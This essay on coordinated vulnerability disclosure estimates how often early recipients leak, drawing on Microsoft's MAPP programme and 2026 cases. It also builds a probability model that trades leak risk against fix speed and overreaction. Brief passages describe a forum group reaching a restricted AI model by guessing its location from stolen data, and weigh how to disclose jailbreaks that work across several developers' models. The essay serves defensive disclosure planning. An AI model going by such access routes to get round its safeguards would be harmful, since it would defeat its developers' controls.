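Telling more defenders about a finding can speed up a fix, but any of them might leak it, and a wider warning can cause more alarm. To weigh these risks, a finder needs some idea of how often people who are told early leak the information. Microsoft has told other companies about unpublished flaws for long enough to give some evidence on this.

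### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies technical details of the flaws beforehand, so their products can block attacks on customers who are slow to install the patches. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not make attack tools. Microsoft lists Accenture, Akamai, and several Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and Baidu, among the partners.

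On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later the company learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was circulating publicly. Wee (2012), a Microsoft director, wrote that the code's details appeared to match what MAPP partners had received. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data from his report in the code. That May, Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Microsoft had removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* identifies the leaked material as proof-of-concept code, a sample program that demonstrates a flaw.

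This confirmed leak seems to have done little damage. The code became public after the patch, and Microsoft knew of no public version that could take over a machine. But Microsoft did not say when DPTech passed the code on, so others may have had it before the patch.

A suspected leak in 2025 would be much more serious if confirmed. Microsoft told MAPP partners about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Microsoft (2025) dates the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day before the patch. It blames two Chinese state groups and a third China-based group, which was installing ransomware by 18 July. The victims included at least half a dozen US government agencies, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025),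 a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

A leak is plausible, mainly because the attacks began 13 days after the first private notice and one day before the patch. Beijing denied any involvement in the hacking, and Microsoft would not discuss its investigation. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving several Chinese partners proof-of-concept code. FDD takes this as apparent confirmation that MAPP information had reached Chinese hackers, but Microsoft had reason to cut access on suspicion alone. The hackers may also have found the flaws themselves. A researcher had broken into SharePoint at a public hacking contest in Berlin that May, so it was known to have flaws. FDD adds that Microsoft reportedly suspected another Chinese group of using MAPP in 2021 to learn about flaws in Exchange, its email server. Hackers used those flaws to break into tens of thousands of organisations.

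Microsoft now gives partners less time to leak flaws before it releases patches. In 2025 it sent out the first SharePoint notice two weeks ahead. Under its current rules, a company that may have to report flaws to its government gets general information but no proof-of-concept code six hours before the patches. Other companies get 24 hours' notice, or five days' once they have a good record. Six hours leaves little time for a hacking team to build an exploit or for a security company to write a defence.

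These cases suggest a rough leak rate. If about 80 partners (an assumed average) received details every month from 2008 to 2025, they had some 16,000 chances to leak. Three known or suspected leaks would then mean about one leak per 5,000 chances. The true rate is probably higher, because a partner that quietly briefed an intelligence service might never be caught.

### Leaks in 2026

In the clearest case involving a restricted AI model, people gained unauthorized access to the model itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed where the model was online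 from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Two weeks later the group still had access, though it had reportedly not used the model for attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. So a list of 50 organisations can greatly understate the number of recipients. If 2,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

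Lindner also assumed that China had obtained access, but his only evidence was how easily the forum group got in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was illicit distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs. This is mildly reassuring, though the report leaves out any misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

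Developers can leak information too. Fortune learned about Mythos before the April announcement because a security lapse had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

Some people break embargoes by accident. In October a forum user revealed flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, before the agreed date. The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, treats this as a late slip in a successful search.

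Others break embargoes for attention. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, describes how the security company Semgrep prepared for the disclosure of a serious flaw with about a day's notice. Another company published its own post about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch.

A leak can be hard to tell from independent rediscovery. On 7 May, The Record reports, somebody published an exploit for a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag that was still under embargo. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* identifies that person as a developer who had found the flaw independently and broke the embargo by accident, rather than someone who had been told about it. Telling fewer people would not have prevented this, but a faster patch might have.

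### When more recipients are worth the risk

A simple model can show how the two dangers trade off. All of its inputs are illustrative. Suppose a finder tells *n* recipients, and each has a chance *p* of leaking the finding to someone hostile before the fix. *S*(*T*) is the chance that no hostile party rediscovers the finding before the fix arrives at time *T*. The chance that someone hostile knows before the fix is

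*H* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ × *S*(*T*)

Here *H* is a probability, although it stood for harm in earlier formulas. The finding stays safe only if every recipient keeps quiet and nobody hostile finds it independently, so the formula multiplies those two chances and subtracts the result from 1.

Under Plan A, testers tell one developer, who needs 90 days to fix the problem. Under Plan B, they tell 50 parties, who together can fix it in ten days. If each party independently has a chance *p* = 1% of leaking, the chance that the secret is kept is 99% under Plan A but only 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, under Plan B.

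If rediscovery happens at 15% a year, *S*(*T*) is 0.85 raised to the power *T*/365. That gives a 96.1% chance that no hostile actor finds the problem within 90 days, and a 99.6% chance that none finds it within ten. *H* is about 4.9% for Plan A and 39.8% for Plan B, so telling only the developer is much safer.

Suppose that hostile parties rediscover half of these findings within 60 days, as they might when many people search with similar AI models. *S*(*T*) becomes 0.5 raised to the power *T*/60, which is 35.4% for 90 days and 89.1% for 10 days. *H* rises to 65.0% for Plan A but only to 46.1% for Plan B, so the ranking reverses.

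| Speed of hostile rediscovery | *H* for Plan A | *H* for Plan B | Plan B is safer if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% within a year | 4.9% | 39.8% | 0.07% |
| 20% within 90 days | 20.8% | 41.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% within 60 days | 65.0% | 46.1% | 1.9% |

The middle row uses roughly the rate that researchers found for Android flaws before AI sped up the search. At a *p* of 1%, the plans tie when hostile parties rediscover half of all findings within about 113 days.

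The leak rate matters as much as the speed of rediscovery. Plan B is safer in every row if the leak rate is one in 5,000 (0.02%), as Microsoft's programme suggests, but Plan A is safer in every row if it is 2%. Nobody knows the real rate for AI findings, and it probably varies widely between, say, a hospital's IT department and a small team at a chip company.

By the same arithmetic, telling one more party is worthwhile if it brings the fix forward by more than about *p*/*λ* days, where *p* is the chance that the recipient leaks and *λ* is the chance of hostile rediscovery per day. If *p* is 1% and the chance of rediscovery is 15% a year, each new recipient has to bring the fix forward by about 23 days. If hostile parties rediscover half of the capabilities within 60 days, 21 hours is enough. Plan B adds 49 recipients and brings the fix forward by 80 days, or about 1.6 days per recipient,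 which is enough at the faster rate of rediscovery but not at the slower one.

However, the 50 recipients will not contribute equally. The engineers who maintain the faulty component may save weeks, while the fiftieth company on the list may save no time. If the ten most useful parties could finish in 15 days, telling only them would give an *H* of about 24% with fast rediscovery, which is much better than either plan.

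### Adding the cost of overreaction

A wider warning is also more likely to reach someone who overreacts. Let *q* be the chance of an overreaction, *C* the damage it would cause, and *D* the damage from hostile use if someone hostile learns of the finding before the fix. A plan's expected damage is then *HD* + *qC*.

Suppose *q* is 20% under Plan B and zero under Plan A. With fast rediscovery, Plan A costs 0.650*D* and Plan B costs 0.461*D* + 0.2*C*, so Plan B is better only if *C* is below about 0.95*D*. For example, if hostile use would do $500 million of damage, Plan B is better only if an overreaction would cost less than about $470 million. With rediscovery at 15% a year, Plan A is better even if overreaction costs nothing.

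For a finding that turns out to be trivial, *D* is close to zero and almost any overreaction does more harm than it prevents. Published evidence suggests that Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was such a finding. Checking a finding against other models first therefore gives the finder a better estimate of *D* and gives recipients less reason to panic. If checking lowers *q* under Plan B from 20% to 5%, the wider warning is worth giving as long as *C* is below about 3.8*D*.

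Assuming that *q* is zero under Plan A favors that plan too much, because Amazon told the developer first and the government still forced Fable 5 offline. If *q* is 10% under Plan A and 20% under Plan B, Plan A is better only when *C* is more than 1.9*D*.

Fear of a leak can also cause an overreaction. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the decision who said officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it got in. Anthropic said officials had not raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If the source is right, giving more companies access to Mythos contributed to the shutdown, even though nobody had publicly shown that any of them leaked it. The formula leaves out this link because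 it adds the harms from leaks and overreaction as separate terms.

### Safeguards, outside systems and capabilities

When a jailbreak affects one company's model, the developer can usually repair the safeguard alone. Telling 49 other parties would make a leak more likely without speeding up the repair. A second recipient is still useful if the developer ignores the report, because *T* then has no limit until somebody applies pressure.

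A jailbreak that works on several developers' models is different because each developer has to fix it. Suppose five developers each need 20 days, *p* is 1%, and hostile parties rediscover half of such jailbreaks within 60 days. If the finder waits for each company to finish before telling the next, the last repair arrives on day 100 and *H* is about 70%. If the finder tells all five on the same day, the same number of companies learn the secret, but the repairs are finished by day 20 and *H* is about 25%.

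For a weakness in someone else's software, the right number of recipients depends on who has to do the work. The volunteers behind FreeType closed their reports within days, so involving anyone else would have saved almost no time. Fixing Meltdown required chip, operating system and cloud companies to work in parallel. Open-source maintainers with thousands of reports waiting need people who will write and check patches, and a recipient who only reads the reports adds risk without helping. Security companies like Microsoft's partners rarely shorten *T*, but they can lower *D* by blocking attacks while customers wait to install a patch.

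Weaknesses in widely used encryption are the model's most extreme case. If replacing the encryption takes four years and rediscovery runs at 15% a year, there is only about a 52% chance that nobody hostile finds the weakness in that time, even with no leaks. At the faster rate, the chance is practically zero. The advice to upgrade reveals little about the attack, so the finder can give that advice to everyone and apply the formula only to sharing the attack method, with a small *n*.

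News of a dangerous capability is of little use to attackers who cannot get the model. Leaked access to the model or its weights matters more, as the Mythos break-in showed. Finders can therefore warn many defenders about a capability with little risk from leaks, but they should limit the number of people with access to the model much more strictly. For most such warnings, the main drawback of adding recipients is that they may overreact.

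*S*(*T*) also has a different shape for capabilities. Hostile parties may have to wait for an openly available model to catch up, which took four to seven months on cyber tasks in UK AISI's comparison. *S*(*T*) could therefore stay near 100% for several months and then fall quickly. A plan that prepares hospitals and power companies in three months would keep most of its value, while one that takes a year could be too late even if nobody leaked the secret.

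Biological findings can include a usable method for causing enormous damage, so a leak rate that would be tolerable for a browser flaw may be unacceptable for instructions that help someone make a pathogen. The Microsoft researchers who found the gap in DNA screening sensibly gave the redesigned sequences first to people who could reduce *T*.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats leaks as independent, but the forum group got into Mythos by combining a contractor's access with data stolen from a different company. One break-in at a shared contractor or reporting platform could expose every recipient's copy. For a given *p*, the chance of any leak is lower when leaks happen together. If either all 50 recipients leak or none does, that chance is 1% rather than 39.5%. A finder should check whether recipients share systems before multiplying their risks.

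The formula also uses the same *p* for every recipient, although some have their own motives or legal duties to disclose. Suppose 49 of the 50 parties each have a 1% chance of leaking, but the last has a 50% chance because its government will demand the information. The chance of any leak rises from 39.5% to about 69%. Leaving out that one party reduces the risk more than leaving out 30 of the others. Microsoft's reduced access for companies with mandatory reporting duties follows this logic, though it places honest firms under the same limit as dishonest ones.

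Promises alone will not stop leaks. DPTech had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the company that upset Space Rogue presumably expected to gain more from the attention than it lost in trust. The most obvious penalty is to deny the leaker early access next time, but that works only if the other participants can identify who leaked. Even so, Fox (2026), writing for the Linux distributor Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed cannot replace a process built on trust between people.

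*H* also doesn't account for how long attackers have the information. A leak the day before a fix counts as much as one on the first day, although it does far less damage. If every leak happens immediately and rediscovery is at 15% a year, attackers have the information for an average of about 2.7 days under Plan A and 4.0 under Plan B, so the plans are much closer than on *H*, where they score 4.9% and 39.8%. With fast rediscovery, the averages are about 35 days and 4 days, and Plan B's advantage becomes much larger.

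These averages assume that the danger ends at time *T*, but a fix may be incomplete. ProPublica reports that hackers bypassed the SharePoint patch of 8 July 2025, and that Microsoft had to issue a stronger one. A plan that delivers a poor fix in ten days may therefore be worse than one that delivers a working fix in 30.

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In August 2026 the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy repaired a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the OCaml language. He reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that within minutes of posting the proposed fix publicly, he saw probes for that flaw in his server logs. He was also the developer Schneier quoted as finding an exploit from a rough hint. For open-source software, then, *p* should include careless hints as well as leaks of the full details, and *T* should run until most users have installed the patch.

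If there will never be a fix, *T* has no end, and under any steady rate of rediscovery *H* approaches 100% for both plans. This may be the case once someone has published the weights of a model with a dangerous capability. Secrecy can still delay hostile use, which helps if defenders use the time to reduce *D*, for example by screening DNA orders, stocking vaccines or keeping offline copies of hospital records. The finder then has to consider what each recipient could do to limit the damage after attackers learn of the finding.
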